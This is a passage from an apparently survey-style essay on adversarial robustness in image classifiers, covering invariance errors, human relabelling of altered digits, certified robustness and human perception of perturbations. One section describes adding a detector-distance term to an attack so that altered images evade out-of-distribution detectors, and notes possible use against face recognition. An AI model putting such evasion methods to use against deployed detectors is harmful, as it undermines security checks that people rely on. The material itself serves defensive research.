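To test this explanation, Jacobsen and colleagues gave every training digit one extra pixel whose position revealed its class. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images. When they removed the pixel from the test images, the network mislabelled 73.8% of them, although the digits were still legible. In another version, each class had its own type of background texture during training. When they paired the textures with digits at random, the error rate was 87.8%. Because the researchers planted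 the alternative feature themselves, the experiments show clearly that a network with standard training can ignore a feature that matters. These results don't identify which features a network trained on ordinary photographs ignores.

### Taking the label out of the leftovers

The proposed remedy adds a second classifier that tries to read the label from the leftover numbers. During training, the second classifier learns to succeed, while the network learns to make it fail and still give the correct label from its own scores. Let p_s be the probability that the network's scores give to the correct label, and p_n the probability that the second classifier gives to it. The aim is then:

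min over the network, max over the second classifier, of E[ −log p_s + log p_n ]

The network's steps are reversible, so they can't destroy information about the label. Making the second classifier fail therefore requires moving that information out of the leftovers. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a term that steadies training and encourages the scores and leftovers to vary independently.

They support the method with a theorem about images that someone alters after training. It makes three assumptions:

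- Training removes all information about the label from the leftovers, so I(y; z_n) = 0.
- The alteration doesn't put any back.
- On the altered images, the leftovers don't make the scores more informative: I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s). This would fail if, for example, the label depended on whether two switches matched, since neither switch alone reveals anything.

Under the first two assumptions, I(y; z_n) is zero for the altered images, so the second equation above reduces to I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n). By the third assumption, this is at most I(y; z_s). The scores therefore contain all the information about the label that remains in the altered images. The theorem doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the network may decode that information incorrectly.

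With this method, recombining two images of handwritten digits now changed the style of the digit but not which digit it was. The error rate on ordinary test images stayed almost the same, at 0.38%. But training did not fully meet the theorem's first assumption, because a classifier that read only the leftovers still got 72.3% of the digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The planted-feature tests also show a partial improvement. With the same reversible network, the new loss cut the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% when the telltale pixel was missing, and from 73.7% to 60.0% when the textures were random. The paper reports a larger improvement of up to 38%, but that figure compares the new method with a ResNet, so some of the gain comes from changing the network. Jacobsen and colleagues tried the new loss only on digits, and it requires a reversible network that separates out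 the information it doesn't use to classify.

### Pictures that lose their subject

A classifier can also keep its label when the object disappears and nothing recognisable replaces it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed a related failure with images they called "fooling images". They started from random images, altered them at random, and repeatedly kept the versions that most increased a network's confidence in some class. Some results looked like television static and others like abstract patterns, but the network labelled many of them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. An image labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, but no recognisable starfish.

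Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that an ordinary classifier learns only to separate the classes from one another. It divides the entire space of possible images, so the region it assigns to starfish can be far larger than the region that real photographs of starfish occupy. When they added fooling images to the ImageNet training set as a separate class, the median confidence in newly made fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method did not help on handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

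Feather and colleagues tested such images on people. They started with noise and adjusted it until a chosen stage of a network produced nearly the same numbers for it as for a real photograph. Groups of about 20 people sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. People could usually recognise the object when the match was at an early stage, but they did little better than chance when it was at one of the last stages, even though the networks still recognised those images as well as the original photographs.

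The same thing happened with networks trained without labels to treat different crops of one photograph as similar. This limits Jacobsen and colleagues' explanation, because cross-entropy on labels can't be the only cause if networks trained another way also develop harmful invariances.

Another approach starts with a real photograph and requires a large change. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it on ImageNet classifiers in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*. At the largest change they tested, the attacked network kept its original label for about 65–91% of images, depending on the method, while other networks gave that label to fewer than 5%. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use such an image to pass as an authorised user of a face-recognition system.

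Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, asked whether the altered images are unrecognisable. His attack reverses PGD by lowering the loss for the original label instead of raising it, and by using the projection to push the image out to a minimum distance instead of holding it within a maximum. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the largest Euclidean distance was 16, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 29% of its full range. The table gives the share of images that received the original label at that distance.

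| | Unaltered | Altered by the attack | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network under attack (ResNet-18) | 100% | 100% | not reported |
| Independent network (VGG-11) | 93% | 48.5% | 14.5% |
| People (pilot study) | 85% | 8% | 5% |

The 100% figures partly reflect selection, because Borji kept only images that the attacked network labelled correctly before and after the change. The selection made little difference, though, because the attack succeeded almost every time. The noise control shows that the size of a change doesn't alone determine how recognisable the picture remains, since VGG-11 performed much better on the attacked images than on images with equally large noise.

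That result did not hold for ImageNet photographs. For these, Borji used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, as the independent recogniser. At the largest change, CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked images and 61% of the images with random noise.

Only five people took part, and the 8% figure comes from 12 judgements. The human data are too limited to tell whether people find the attacked images easier or harder to recognise than the noisy ones. But the overall drop was steep, and at the two largest changes people chose "cannot tell" 78% and 83% of the time.

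Those answers also show that Borji's images, unlike the recombined pictures, lose their original class without gaining a new one, so their true label is the garbage class ⊥. By the definition given earlier, they are not invariance adversarial examples, unlike the digits that Tramèr and colleagues turned into other digits within a fixed budget. The classifier is still wrong about Borji's images, because the right answer would be "none of these".

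### Trying to detect them

One possible defence is an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. Borji tested several on the CIFAR-10 images, each set to wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary photographs. Two of them, one using the network's highest confidence and the other an "energy" score calculated from all its class scores, flagged none of the altered images. Both classify an input as normal when the network responds strongly to some class, and the attack produces such a response by lowering the loss for the original label.

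A detector that examined the network's inner features did much better. It measured the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and those typical of each class, which accounts for how much features normally vary. It caught every altered image with ResNet-18, but never more than half with a small vision transformer.

Borji then gave the attacker a reason to avoid detection by adding the detector's distance, d, to the quantity that the attack minimises:

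J(x', y) + λ · d(x')

λ controls how much weight the attack puts on avoiding detection. With ResNet-18, the detector went from catching 100% of the altered images to catching none when the attack used a small λ. The network still gave at least 99% of them their original label, and the changes were as large as before. The attack also evaded a detector that Borji had fitted to different data, so an attacker wouldn't need a copy of the detector in use.

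Adversarial training did not stop the attack either. Borji tested a network that still labelled 45% of images correctly under a PGD attack, and the network kept its original label for every heavily altered image.

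## Why defending within a fixed distance trades one error for the other

Adversarial training rewards a classifier for giving the same answer to every image within the budget. An extreme way to meet this goal is to label every picture "3". No perturbation can then cause a sensitivity error, but every 5 and every 8 is also labeled a 3. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, used this case to argue that measuring accuracy and resistance to small changes isn't enough, and that a test also has to check whether the classifier's answer changes when the true label does.

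Real defended classifiers are far more accurate than that program, but their training pushes them in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues explained why in 2020 and measured the effect on handwritten digits.

### When the distance and the oracle disagree

A distance budget assumes that a small distance means the same true label. Tramèr and colleagues turn this assumption into a definition. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same true label as x are closer to it than any image with a different true label. In symbols, whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x):

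dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

A single exception is enough to make a distance misaligned, and the usual distances have many exceptions. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moves the image a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original. People can't see random noise of the same size when it is spread over the whole photograph. The same problem arises in any collection of photographs with small objects, because covering a small object changes only a small part of the picture.

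The earlier example of a 3 that became a 5 when 20 pixels changed helps show why misalignment causes trouble. Someone could also scatter specks over 60 pixels of the original image and leave a messy but obvious 3. Adversarial training aims to make a classifier keep the original label for every image within the budget. The table shows what happens if a classifier fully meets that goal.

| Pixels the attacker may change | The speckled 3 (60 pixels) | The 3 redrawn as a 5 (20 pixels) |
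|---|---|---|
| 10 | No protection | The classifier can still answer 5 |
| 30 | No protection | The classifier must answer 3, which is wrong |
| 60 | The classifier must answer 3, which is right | The classifier must answer 3, which is wrong |

The budget must be at least 60 to protect the speckled 3, but below 20 to leave the classifier free to recognise the 5, so no budget can do both. Any budget from 20 to 59 meets neither condition.

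Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different real label, which is 20 pixels here. We can picture all the images of a 3 as an irregular region and the budget as a circle around one point in it. A circle small enough to stay inside the region leaves out many other 3s, while a larger one extends into the region of 5s.

A budget above ε* guarantees an invariance error if training succeeds completely, while a budget below ε* makes sensitivity errors possible but not certain. The threshold also varies from image to image. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues notes that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so one budget for a whole dataset can be too small for some images and too large for others.

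This argument applies to a training goal that uses distance as a substitute for meaning, not to every classifier. A classifier that always matched the oracle would make neither error.

### A perfect distance would already be a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance to use instead is as hard as solving the original classification task.

Suppose someone has a perfectly aligned distance for handwritten digits and stores one image of each digit. They can classify a new image by measuring its distance to each of the ten stored images and choosing the label of the closest one. If the new image is a 5, alignment guarantees that the stored 5 is closer than the other nine, so the label is right. The same is true for every digit, so these ten measurements can replace a trained classifier.

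The proof also works in reverse. Given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Images with the same true label are then at distance 0 from each other and 1 from all others, so this distance is perfectly aligned.

The result still allows useful approximations. Someone who only wants protection from very faint noise can use a crude distance with a small budget. But defining what counts as a small change in meaning is at least as hard as recognising the meaning.

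### Turning one digit into another

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues needed images that people would label differently after a limited change. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large perturbations. Their automated method for the changed-pixel count works as follows, with an 8 as the starting image:

1. Take the training images of all the other digits and make extra copies by slightly rotating, shifting, slanting and resizing them. These changes should not alter which digit an image shows.
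2. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Here it was a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into patches.
4. Apply each combination of patches to the 8, and use an image-generating network to score how much each result resembles a real digit.

In this case, only one of the three patches was needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Leaving out unnecessary patches halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of their 784 pixels.

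Under a maximum-change budget, the method can change every pixel but can't fully draw or erase a stroke, so it blends the original image towards the other digit as far as the budget allows. At a budget of 0.4, a black pixel can become medium grey (0.4) and a white pixel can fade to 0.6.

Neither method uses a classifier. Every model received the same set of images, so the images were not tailored to the weaknesses of any particular defence.

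### How people and classifiers labelled the digits

The researchers made 100 images automatically for each distance. One of them also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that kept the changes within the allowed distance. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them ordinary and half altered. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 ordinary digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

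By the 70% agreement rule described earlier, the automated method changed the true label of 55% of images when distance was measured by the number of changed pixels. With a maximum change of 0.3, the true label changed for 21% of the automated images and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%, so the automated method greatly underestimates how often a change of that size can alter a digit's true label.

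The 55% figure may be slightly too high. The paper lists 55 images with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement. These add up to 107, but there were only 100 images. The 2019 version gives 48 for the first group, which brings the total to 100. The 55 may include images whose most common label changed without reaching 70% agreement.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful images to six classifiers. The table shows how often each classifier's output matched the new label people had chosen. An asterisk marks a change the defence was not designed to withstand.

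| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Maximum change 0.3 | Maximum change 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training, maximum change 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| PGD training, Euclidean distance 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
| Sparse Fourier defence, for pixel count | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS, which models how each digit looks | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, which first makes every pixel black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

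All six classifiers agreed with people on 99% of ordinary digits. On the altered digits, every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one in every column. But the undefended network was still far from perfect, and some percentages come from few images. Only 21 automated images succeeded at 0.3, so each accounts for about 5% in that column.

The undefended network did better at 0.4 than at 0.3. Both columns include only images that people relabelled, and a classifier is more likely to miss a change in the true label when a smaller change to the image is enough to cause it.

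Binary-ABS shows how a defence can cause the problem. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black or white, so rounding each one to the nearest extreme removes most changes smaller than 0.5 and protects strongly against faint noise. But rounding also deletes a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.4, which a person can easily see on a black background. If someone adds such strokes to turn a 1 into a 4, the classifier receives the original 1. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, Binary-ABS had 60% robust accuracy under the conventional test, which treats the original label as correct. On the images that people had relabelled at the same limit, it was right 8% of the time.

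Because the defences in the table differ in many ways besides their budgets, the researchers trained the same network with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network's labels for the altered digits matched people's. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

The benefits of this training ended abruptly at the training budget, but the harm extended beyond it. A network trained at 0.2 kept the original label on only 6% of images under a PGD attack at 0.3, yet it was still worse than an undefended network at detecting real changes of digit at 0.3 and above. A smaller budget therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

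### A correct proof about the wrong question

Certified robustness replaces trial attacks with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the classifier's label.

One common method, interval bound propagation, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a classifier takes two pixels, 0.9 and 0.2, and its score is twice the first minus the second. A positive score means "cat". If each pixel may change by 0.1, the first lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. Since this is positive, no permitted change can alter the label, and there is no need to search for attacks. In a deep network, the program repeats this calculation layer by layer.

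Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. For at least 87% of test digits, a proof guaranteed that the classifier would give the dataset's label to every image within that budget.

The classifier gave the original label to 96% of all 100 automated images made at this budget, and it agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. A program that always repeated the original label would have got the same two agreement rates, because people had relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

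The mathematics was correct. If y is the original label, the proof establishes this for every x' within the budget:

f(x') = y

A user wants to know something else:

f(x') = O(x')

The first statement implies the second only if O(x') is still y, and at a budget of 0.4 it often isn't. When a permitted change alters a digit's true label, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will misclassify the altered digit. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, describing robust accuracy as a measure of stability, not correctness.

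A certificate can also mislead when the budget is small. Researchers usually compute it from a clean test image with a known label, but a deployed classifier has to use whatever image arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that the classifier can then issue a certificate for the wrong label. The certificate gives a distance within which the classifier's label will stay the same, but doesn't show that the label is right or that the image is untouched.

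Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and gives one particular label 75% of the time. A standard certification method would certify its answer for every image, although the classifier recognises nothing. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out distances too small to be worth searching, and they conclude that current certificates may give users a false sense of security. They are criticising how people interpret and use certificates. The guarantee is as strong as it sounds if the input is clean, the classifier labels it correctly and the budget is small enough to preserve the input's meaning.

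### Why ordinary tests miss the fault

The certified classifier made few mistakes on ordinary digits, which is surprising for a classifier that ignores changes that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and images with different labels are usually far apart. A classifier can therefore keep its label constant over a large area around each training image without reaching an image of another digit in the dataset. The altered digits lie in the gaps between these images, which the test set doesn't cover either.

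The images must also contain a feature that predicts the label and survives large perturbations, which the researchers call an overly robust feature. One example is the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum. For handwriting in general, this number is probably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but it is fairly informative in MNIST. Changing pixels by up to 0.4 hardly affects it because so few are close to the halfway point.

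They illustrate the idea with a toy model. Each input has two main features:

- The true feature is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. Its sign determines the true label.
- The substitute feature is 1 or −1. In the world at large, it matches the true label only slightly more often than chance.

The full model also has many weaker features, which we leave out here. People often discard unusual examples when they build a dataset, which can make the substitute feature look much more reliable than it is. With one choice of the model's settings, that feature matches the true label 50.5% of the time in the world but 95.5% in the dataset, so a classifier that uses only that feature will score 95.5% on an ordinary test.

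Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.6. Starting from an input whose true feature is 0.5 and whose substitute feature is 1, the attacker subtracts 0.6 from both. The true feature becomes −0.1, so the true label changes. The substitute feature becomes 0.4, which is still positive, so the classifier still assigns the old label.

We can compare this classifier with one that uses only the true feature and is therefore always right. The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers under the worst permitted change.

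| | Uses the true feature | Uses the substitute feature |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 0.4, scored against the original label | 100% | 95.5% |
| Budget 0.6, scored against the original label | 0% | 95.5% |
| Budget 0.6, scored against the true label after the change | 100% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.4, the conventional test correctly favours the perfect classifier. At 0.6, that classifier scores zero, because an attacker can always change the true label and the test counts the correct new answer as a mistake. Adversarial training at 0.6 would therefore favour the substitute feature. The toy model shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does in real datasets.

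The example also suggests a partial remedy. If the designers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training so that the classifier can't rely on it. This is a form of data augmentation, or adding altered copies of the training examples. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST by having the attacker slightly rotate and shift each digit before adding a perturbation. When large perturbations were allowed, it became harder to train a network to keep its original answers, and the networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits. But those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

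### How far the result applies to photographs

The digit experiments allowed very large changes. Each pixel could change by up to 0.4, or 102 of the 255 brightness steps, which is about 13 times the standard limit for CIFAR-10 and 25 times the one for ImageNet. People rarely see a different object after changes within those smaller limits, so the labels used for the *RobustBench* scores are much less likely to be wrong for the changed images than those used for the MNIST certificate.

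The margin isn't enormous, however. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. In another study they cite, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Some researchers had already tried to train CIFAR-10 classifiers to withstand changes of 32/255.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that perturbed CIFAR-10 images look like the originals at 8/255. At 16/255 some look partly like another class, and at 32/255 many have clearly changed. In one example, a frog at 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training would teach the network to call it a frog.

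Doubling the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%, but raised its robust accuracy at 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7%. With TRADES, another widely used training method, the larger budget lowered both accuracy on unaltered images, from 80.5% to 75.3%, and robust accuracy at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%. Contradictory labels are a plausible cause of these drops, but larger perturbations also make training harder for other reasons, so the drops alone don't measure the labels' effect.

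How much an image can change before it starts to look like another class also depends on its contrast. Examples from Addepalli and colleagues suggest that low-contrast images reach that point at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. As with the digits, one budget cannot suit every image.

Evidence on networks adversarially trained at the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 is mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues, who altered a photograph of a goose to look like a terrier without changing the classifier's answer, also applied their method to such networks. They blended a starting photograph, in different proportions, with two altered versions that looked like other objects. Across all the blends, average confidence in the starting class was 56% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 83% for an adversarially trained one, even though the latter was less confident about the original photographs. The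 adversarially trained network therefore responded less to changes in content.

The pattern was less clear for DeiT-S, a vision transformer. Its adversarially trained version averaged 59% over the blends, against 68% for the ordinary one, and the pictures meant to look like another object kept visible traces of the original. These tests also used changes far larger than the 4/255 budget, so they show how training affected the networks' behaviour outside it, but not whether true labels change within it.

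Some evidence points the other way. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found that adversarially trained networks make it hard to find two pictures with different content but nearly identical class scores. Both findings can be true, because matching every class score is much harder than keeping the same top label. Adversarial training could make the scores more informative overall and still keep the label constant over too large an area.

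The argument doesn't depend on pictures, and researchers have reported an equivalent trade-off in text. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) found it in graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. The study used artificial networks of links, for which the best possible answer is known, so it could identify when a change in the links altered that answer. In one setting, 43% of the robustness that a conventional test would credit to a perfectly robust classifier came from keeping its original answer after the best answer had changed.

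### Training against both errors

If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that turn one digit into another, one possible fix is to train it on the altered images with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They generated 500 altered digits with the automated method described above and asked ten people to label them. They used 100 handmade images from the earlier research for the final test of invariance errors.

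| Training | Ordinary digits | Sensitivity examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD, budget 0.3) | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial first, invariance examples afterwards | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows reproduce the trade-off. When the researchers added the invariance examples afterwards, the network lost much of its earlier protection. Training on both kinds together worked better, but it did not beat the specialised networks at their own tasks. This compromise makes sense for someone who expects both kinds of attack. The researchers calculated that it gives the best overall accuracy if invariance examples make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks.

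Further training with labels assigned by the algorithm instead of by people reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. An automated attack can fail to change what people see, and training on those failures teaches the network wrong answers.

The results also varied a lot during training. At one point the combined method reached 87% on sensitivity examples and 76% on invariance examples, but choosing that point by its test results would overstate how well the method works. The experiment covered one small network and one simple dataset, and having people label altered photographs on the scale of ImageNet would be much more expensive.

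Addepalli and colleagues avoided human labels. Later in training, their method alternates between two kinds of perturbed image. For the first kind, the attack includes a penalty for looking different from the original, as measured by a learned estimate of visual similarity, and the network learns to keep its answer. For the second kind, the attack has no such penalty, so the image may start to resemble another class. The network's target is then a mixture of its answers for the original image and a strongly perturbed one. A frog that has begun to look like a deer might get a target of 70% frog and 30% deer.

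On their largest CIFAR-10 network, this raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 56.2% with a strong existing method to 58.0%. At 16/255, under attacks that tend to preserve the true label, it rose from 30.9% to 35.3%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 85%, so the method reduced sensitivity errors without the usual loss of accuracy. But the researchers used the network's own predictions in place of the oracle, and they did not test whether the network gave the correct new label when an image had changed class.

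### Replacing the distance or computing the oracle

Muthukumar and colleagues changed the way of measuring perturbations instead. Their measure, called projected displacement, takes account of a change's direction as well as its size. It uses training images from other classes to estimate which directions lead towards a different label. For a starting image x, a perturbation δ and a set of such directions u, the exact version of the measure is:

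d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all u, of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u)

Here δ · u is how far the perturbation moves the image in direction u, and g(x, u) is how far the image can move in that direction before its true label changes. If the label changes after 10 units, a perturbation of 8 units in that direction scores 0.8. A perturbation of the same Euclidean size at right angles to every label-changing direction scores 0. Blur and random noise can therefore score low even when they change many pixels a lot.

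The exact version gives a score of at least 1 to every perturbation that changes the true label. But calculating it requires the oracle, because it depends on where the true label changes, as the proof about aligned distances predicts. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the directions from training images, and the estimate can miss changes that those images don't represent. On ImageNet, the estimated version separated harmless changes from label-changing ones about as well as DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements of similarity. It doesn't need such a network, which is an advantage because attackers can fool learned measures of similarity too.

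In a few tasks, a computer can calculate the true answer for an altered image. *Training Image Derivatives* (Avrutskiy, 2023) studies a network that estimates the positions of a cube's corners from a small picture of the cube. A program draws each picture from six numbers, three for the cube's position and three for its rotation. The paper defines the correct answer for any altered picture as the cube whose drawing is closest to it in Euclidean distance.

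This lets us work out how the answer should change under a small perturbation. Part of the perturbation may match how the picture changes when the cube moves or turns, and the answer should change accordingly. The rest doesn't correspond to any movement of the cube, so it shouldn't affect the answer. Avrutskiy trained the network to respond to the first part and ignore the second, whereas ordinary robust training would teach it to ignore both.

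The resulting network was twice as robust and five times as accurate as the best one trained to keep its answer constant. Making the network larger improved the results further, which did not happen with conventional training. The trade-off disappeared because the training no longer treated every small change as meaningless. The method needs a smooth mathematical description of how the pictures vary, which exists for a drawn cube and for some scientific imaging problems, but nobody has one for photographs of dogs and cats.

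## Comparing robust classifiers with human judgement

Human judgement is still the only practical way to determine the correct label for a photograph, so the scores in the previous sections depend on how reliable human labels are. It also matters whether classifiers that withstand small changes categorize pictures the way people do, because most users would expect them to.

### How reliable human labels are

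One person's label is not very reliable. According to *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), individual annotators matched the official labels of CIFAR-10 photographs only about 82% of the time. Agreement is much higher when many people's labels are pooled. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the official labels of the CIFAR-10 test images with about 50 human votes per image, and the most common vote differed from the official label for only 0.8% of the images.

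ImageNet's labels are much worse. Many of its 1,000 classes are hard for a non-specialist to tell apart, and many of its photographs show several things. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled the standard test photographs, and Guo calculates from the new labels that 11.1% of the original ones are wrong. An earlier relabelling puts the figure at 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first estimated 6%, then raised this to nearly 20% after experts reviewed images that its automatic screening had not flagged.

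Labelling errors are concentrated among the images that classifiers get wrong. When all 66 classifiers Guo analysed got an image wrong, the label was wrong 61% of the time. Only 11% of these images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Some apparent classifier failures on ImageNet are therefore labelling errors, whether or not an attacker has altered the images.

People also disagree about images that lie between two categories. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated 19,952 images close to the point where a neural network switches from one digit to another, and collected 123,000 judgements from 246 people, who often gave different answers for the same image. The share of people who choose each digit describes such an image better than a single true label does.

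### Why robust accuracy might stop at 90%

In 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 71%, although ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computation would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. From the results they derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the size of the network and the amount of data. For artificial images as good as real ones, one version of the law is:

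loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but the 0.48 remains. The researchers converted loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

With 316 million weights and 100 million images, the loss is about 0.68 and the accuracy about 75%. Increasing both tenfold takes roughly a hundred times the computation and raises accuracy to about 81%. As both grow without limit, the loss approaches 0.48 and accuracy levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take around 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

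The law indicated that earlier networks had been too large for the amount of data they learned from. Improving this balance and using more computation produced a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, though the leaderboard's top entry is now slightly higher. The 90% limit is less certain because it lies far beyond any accuracy the researchers measured. A second formula they fitted leaves a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to a limit of about 87% under the same conversion.

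To find out why some error might be unavoidable, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 images, out of 10,000, that the team's best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The three people gave the original label about 64% of the time on average, and did considerably better on the unaltered versions. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

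That is very close to the predicted limit, but the evidence is weak. The predicted limit is an extrapolation, and the human figure comes from three colleagues and an untested assumption. The remaining 10% or so is an average human error rate, which doesn't measure how many images no longer fit their labels. People also got some of the unaltered images wrong, so the attack didn't cause all of their mistakes.

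The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, so the image apparently now showed something else. The rest showed nothing clear. In the earlier notation, the true label had changed to another class for about 3% of the test set and to the garbage class ⊥ for about 4%, all within the standard budget of 8/255.

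As with the relabelled digits, scoring these images against their original labels marks a classifier wrong for correctly giving an image's new label. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore score below 100% on the benchmark.

Removing the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. This correction favours the network, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among its failures. Changes to the other test images may also alter the true label while staying within the budget, and the network may wrongly keep its old answer. AutoAttack doesn't search for such cases, since it looks only for changes in the classifier's answer.

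### Perturbations that sway people

The images that misled Bartoldson's colleagues were made to fool a network, not people. Other researchers have tested whether such perturbations affect human vision, and their results range from a slight bias to a complete change in what people report.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for about 70 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Some images had perturbations computed to fool ten networks at once, which changed each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps. People made more mistakes on these images than on unaltered ones, and more than when the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it. Flipping keeps the perturbation's strength the same but removes nearly all of its effect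 on networks, so the extra mistakes didn't come just from a loss of image quality.

In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, the researchers might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted animal more often than chance. Given unlimited time, however, people generally still recognised the original objects in the perturbed images. The true labels had not changed, so the hurried participants were making sensitivity errors too.

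*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 brightness steps. Participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, they might see two versions of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat.

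With changes of two steps, people chose the version that matched the question 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is tiny but real, since 389 people took part and their choices depended on which class the question named. When people had to label one image at a time, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. They still recognised an omelette, for example, even though the perturbation had shifted their guesses on a question with no right answer.

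Forced choices can also make people and machines seem more alike than they are. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone, reported that people can often predict which label a machine will give to a strange image, including one that looks like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, which they could do without seeing the object.

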